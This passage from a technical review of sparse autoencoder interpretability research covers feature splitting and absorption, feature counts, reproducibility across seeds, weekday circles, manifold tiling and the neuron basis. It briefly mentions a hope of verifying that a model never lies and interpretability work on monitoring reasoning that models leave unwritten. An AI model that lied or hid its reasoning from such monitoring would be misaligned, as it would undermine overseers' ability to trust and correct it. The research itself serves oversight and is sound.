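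Makelov and colleagues compared the best version of this dictionary with an untrained one of 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder vectors at random from the same two clouds, used the same directions for the decoder, and tuned only the overall scale for each penalty weight. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every weight they tried up to about 7. Above that, the two-latent dictionary was active on less than 2% of points. When they trained SAEs with many latents on the same data, those SAEs also used many of their latents. Shi and colleagues cite the result to show that the loss can favour a split where the data contain no finer features.

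This comparison is a numerical estimate, not a proof, and the distribution is very noisy. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 99 comes from noise perpendicular to the line between the centres. The two-latent dictionary can't reconstruct any of this noise, while a thousand random directions can capture some of it. Language model activations probably contain a much smaller share of unstructured noise, though Gao and colleagues suspected that they contain some.

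### When one parent is cheaper than its children

A strong enough penalty has the opposite effect. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a dictionary with only a parent latent has a lower loss than one with only its children. Each child's direction is the parent direction plus a component of length α that is perpendicular to the parent and to the other children's components. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent.

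On a token with k children present, child latents reconstruct the activation vector exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ but misses all k individual parts, which adds a squared error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when α²k + λ is less than λk, so the boundary is at

λ = α² k/(k − 1)

| Children present (k) | Boundary | Boundary if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2α² | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.11α² | 0.28 |

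The children have a lower loss than the parent until λ rises above the boundary. When more children occur together, a weaker penalty is enough to merge them. If only one child is present, there is no boundary, because a child latent and a parent latent each add λ to the penalty and only the child reconstructs the input exactly. The child latents then always have the lower loss, provided the dictionary has room for them. This may be the usual case for categories in text, since labradors and poodles, for example, rarely share a token.

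A person would probably want a hierarchy, with a general latent active alongside one for each child's individual part, but neither option has this structure. Although a hierarchical dictionary also reconstructs perfectly, it uses k + 1 latents, so its loss is always λ higher than with the children alone.

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean the collapse of the children into a parent-only dictionary, whereas Chanin and colleagues use it for a parent latent that survives but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. The formula therefore predicts when a family merges, not how often an S latent misses "short". It also compares only two pure strategies, but real dictionaries can mix them.

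In simulations with 30 combinations of settings, the boundary was always within 15% of the predicted value, though this check computes the same two quantities as the formula. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran a better test by training TopK SAEs on artificial data, and the results matched the prediction in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, each with 16 possible children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent as well as latents for the children's individual parts. On Pythia-160m, the team's preregistered measure showed the opposite of the predicted trend. A second measure, which they developed afterwards on 50 families of words, showed the predicted trend on held-out families. The formula's relevance to language models is therefore tentative.

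### What a split is evidence of

Splitting alone is not evidence that a dictionary has found finer features, because the loss can also fall when the dictionary gains a latent for the combination of two features it already represents, for all but a few members of a category, or for random noise. The number of latents in a family, such as the eleven for San Francisco, is therefore not a reliable count of features.

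The splits in real dictionaries are not necessarily artefacts. Researchers chose the toy models' features in advance, but a language model may have finer features than a small dictionary can represent, and giving each its own latent would also lower the loss. Even in absorption, "short" is a real word that is useful for the model to represent.

Supporters of fine latents can reply that these latents often predict different outputs, which a random division of tokens would not explain. The digit and letter latents for base64 are an example. This is a good answer to the example with two noisy clouds.

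The different effects of fine latents are a weaker answer to the example with features A and B. If "the", "algebra" and "machine learning" were three separate features, a latent for "the" in algebra would point along the sum of the "the" and "algebra" features and would favour algebraic words. Its effects would therefore differ from those of a latent for "the" in machine learning, even though neither latent would be a separate feature. A stricter test is whether a fine latent changes the output in a way that the sum of its parts does not. In the toy model it never does, because the latent's direction is exactly the sum of its parts.

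Some splits in real models lack even the weaker kind of support. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The model represents which name came first, a property with only two values. The SAEs spread this property over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that these latents have separate effects on the model's behaviour and found none.

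## Tests for a fixed set of features

If a language model had a fixed set of features, the number found should level off once the dictionary is large enough, and at the same value regardless of the SAE's settings. Dictionaries trained separately on the same activations should contain the same latents. Enlarging a dictionary should add latents for features it had missed, without splitting those it had already found. Researchers have tested each of these predictions. A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because SAE training could fail to find a fixed set even if one exists.

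### A count that levels off

A stable feature count should be easiest to find in a network whose task is fully known. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used networks trained on sparse parity problems, which require determining whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even. The three tasks involved four bits each, so only a limited number of properties were worth representing. The networks had 64 hidden neurons, and the dictionaries had 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times as many.

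Their count is not a tally of latents. They work out each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and compute

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which they call the number of effective features. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2, so latents that barely activate hardly count. Splitting does raise F. If every latent divided into two equal halves, F would double.

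With an L1 strength of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionaries grew. At 0.01, F kept rising over the whole range of dictionary sizes, which the team attributes to splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline. A 100-kilometre ruler cuts across the bays, a one-kilometre ruler follows them, and a one-metre ruler follows the rocks, so the measured length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter, possibly without limit. A growing dictionary might similarly find ever finer features. Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau in the feature count as a sign that, with enough regularisation, the count reflects the network's own structure.

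The plateau is weak evidence of a true count, however, because the L1 strength also sets how much extra latent activity must improve the reconstruction to lower the training loss. Under a strong penalty, a dictionary misses small differences between activations however many latents it has, so its count can stop rising even if the network uses those differences. Here there is a reason to prefer the plateau at 0.1 to the growth at 0.01, because the task was known in advance, but nobody has that knowledge about GPT-4. Bereska and colleagues say that changing the SAE's configuration shifts all the counts, and they recommend F for comparing networks measured in the same way, not as an absolute number.

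The number of effective features seems more meaningful for two tasks. Small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence had 12 and 10 effective features respectively, whether they were compiled from a program or trained from scratch. Compressing the activations into fewer dimensions than that reduced performance, so the count matched the number of dimensions the networks needed. This check works because these networks hardly use superposition. In a model that stores more features than it has dimensions, the width at which performance drops would not reveal how many features there are.

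### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different seeds and so different random initial weights. They matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

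Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for one MLP layer of Pythia-160m, and 30% of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. On Pythia, the overlap also fell as dictionary size increased with everything else held fixed. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no partner in any of the other eight dictionaries. That share fell slowly as more seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

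Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge with scale, and that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses. If there were a fixed list, it seems that larger dictionaries should agree more with each other, because they would cover more of it.

Low overlap between runs does not by itself rule out a fixed set of features, though. If a model had a million equally common features and each run found a random 131,000 of them, two runs would share only 13%. The most frequently active Pythia latents tended to recur in all eight other runs and the rarest in none, although the pattern was less regular in between. This is roughly what would happen if every run found the common features and a different selection of rare ones. Some unshared latents were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US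 Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run seemed unrelated.

Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, which fits the high agreement between the L1 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate how much independent runs would agree.

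In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the GPT-2 residual stream to measure how often individual latents reappear across runs. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Latents seem more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's results, but the matching ignores encoder vectors, and the dictionaries are smaller and were trained on a different part of a different model.

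Removing the stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable latents activate less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group shrank sharply. Stability therefore helps identify latents that reflect something the model has learned, whereas a readable description does not.

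The unstable latents may still reflect something real. Together, their directions span much the same subspace in every run, so Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds the same region and divides it differently. They built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. For those 20, the method could recover only the plane, even though the data had a definite list of features. In GPT-2, the corresponding subspace covers roughly 60% of the dimensions, so finding it again does little to identify the individual features inside it.

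Researchers can also make a dictionary more reproducible without changing the language model. With an L1 penalty and a similar L0, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Reproducibility across seeds therefore depends on the SAE design as well as the language model.

### The circle of weekdays

A list of features is simplest when every feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if rotating or shifting the axes can split it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as with two breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because, for any rotation of the axes,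 knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for multidimensional features by grouping latents from existing dictionaries that had similar decoder directions, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for months and for years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Altering the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day that comes two days after Monday.

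The weekday circle could count as one two-dimensional feature or as seven features, one for each day. Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle represents time as continuous, with early and late hours shifting a day towards its neighbours. If so, a dictionary could divide the circle into any number of latents, as in the earlier example of line angles, and no single division would be correct.

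Later experiments favour seven features, one for each day of the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle of days in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Earlier researchers saw smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output, where the model has little processing left to do.

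Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model represents anything in the gaps between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts about, for example, when a train leaves on Wednesday, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gaps. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the team removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

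If this is right, splitting naturally stops at one latent per weekday, and any further division along the circle would be an artefact. The standard example of a continuous feature would then support the idea of a fixed set of features. But weekdays are an unusually favourable case because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues restrict their conclusion to weekdays and leave continuous properties, such as colour, for future work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses.

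### When new latents tile an old feature

Continuous features could take up a large part of a big dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, which leave a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ), the total loss is

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

A feature that is a single direction with a fixed strength needs only one latent, and a second would not reduce the loss. If all features were like this, N latents would cover the N most common ones. The loss on a feature manifold, however, may fall gradually as more latents tile it, each covering a small region. Adding another latent to a common manifold can therefore reduce the total loss by more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

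They assume that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. Even when only the most common feature in a simulation was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents tiled the manifold.

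Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent responds only to how far an activation extends along its encoder vector. A weak activation along that vector can produce the same response as a strong one at an angle to it, so a latent can't easily be confined to one small region. Real features vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest reason to think that SAEs avoid the problem.

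The value of α is just as uncertain. Michaud and colleagues estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly activation frequency falls across the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries. But the slopes they measured, 0.57 to 0.74, should equal 1 + α in their own formula, which would make α negative, and the problem would not arise. Latent frequencies are also a poor substitute for feature frequencies, because splitting and absorption distort them. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are affected.

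Dense tiling should produce neighbouring latents with almost identical decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates in Gemma Scope dictionaries and found few. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, which had about 262,000 latents, all those neighbours were dead. This check can't detect sparser tiling, because latents spaced evenly around a circle reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only when there are about 26 or more of them.

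Sparser tiling seems common. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represent properties such as years, temperatures and colours. A small fixed group of latents can in principle represent a whole manifold by spanning the few dimensions it occupies, but reconstructions kept improving well beyond that number of latents. The latents overlapped and were partly redundant, which the team calls dilution. For years, some latents activated on every year ending in the same digit, and others carried information about the decade. Because the same curve can be tiled in many equally good ways, Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds also explain why different seeds give different latents.

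They also compared ways of finding the latents that belong to one manifold. Co-activation worked better than decoder similarity, though they tested only three latents for each of three manifolds. If the result holds more widely, a family identified by decoder similarity, like the San Francisco latents, could be missing some members.

So in real dictionaries, several latents tile one continuous feature, and the number of latents therefore overstates the number of features. Nobody has shown that this tiling accounts for most of the latents in a large dictionary.

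### What there would be to count

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for the number of features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured an idealised feature set, which would be a finite or at least definite list that dictionaries show at different resolutions. The stable latents in GPT-2 and the seven weekdays both fit this view. Continuous features could fit it too, because a whole manifold could be one entry. A July 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, argues that whether features are mathematically linear matters more than whether each has only one dimension. According to the note, most interpretability work will probably adapt to multidimensional features with little change.

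Others doubt that there is a well-defined number of features. Lewis Smith argued in 2024 that what he called the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong. Paulo and Belrose cite him for the point that hoping to list every feature seems to presuppose that the network has a unique, objective decomposition and that SAEs can find it. The weaker claim that many properties correspond to directions does not need this assumption. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge direction has a clear effect on Claude whether or not it belongs to a complete list of features.

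Some researchers hoped to use SAEs to verify that a model would never lie, by examining all of its features. If there is no unique decomposition into features, "all of its features" has no definite meaning, and a search through one dictionary could miss a feature that appears in another.

The disagreement between seeds only partly supports this sceptical view. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Local optima can lead training to different features even when a fixed list exists, as happened with the 20 artificial features in a plane, so a better training method might increase agreement. The disagreement would be stronger evidence against a fixed list if several different decompositions all reached the best possible loss, as Bhalla and colleagues expect for manifolds.

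A feature count can also be definite relative to a purpose. Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose the best dictionary size for a given level of accuracy, while Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. The resulting number is useful, but it is not a property of the model alone, since a different accuracy or task would give a different number.

A complete list of features has also become a less central goal at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to urgent needs, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that models do not write down, rather than to any conclusion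 about whether a complete list exists.

### Neurons as the units

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the model's own neurons are better units than the latents of any dictionary. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and weak interpretability tools. With the same model size and training data but later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

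Mixed neurons, which respond to several features, are ambiguous evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can produce them even when the feature directions are perpendicular, in which case there can't be more features than dimensions. If each neuron's axis lies between several feature directions, the neuron responds to all of them.

Other results suggest that neurons are at least practical units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed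 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), notes that the sparsity figures come from a single model, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to keep the increase in loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9%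 to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Using neurons would avoid several of the problems with dictionaries. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, and they don't split when a researcher chooses a larger dictionary or depend on an SAE's seed. If Cammarata is right about superposition, researchers also have less reason to assume that a layer must contain far more features than dimensions, which was the original motivation for very large dictionaries.

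But the number of neurons would not give the missing feature count, because the model's designers choose it, just as researchers choose a dictionary's size. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so concepts and neurons do not match one to one. Using neurons would also move the seed problem from the dictionary to the language model. Neurons matched even less well than latents did across the two one-layer models that Bricken and colleagues compared.

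Interpretable neurons would not explain the splits in the largest dictionaries either, because the Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries describe the residual stream, to which attention layers and many MLP neurons contribute. Knowing what each neuron does would not by itself show whether the eleven San Francisco latents match distinctions that Claude uses, but it could help researchers test this by checking whether different neurons respond to each latent.
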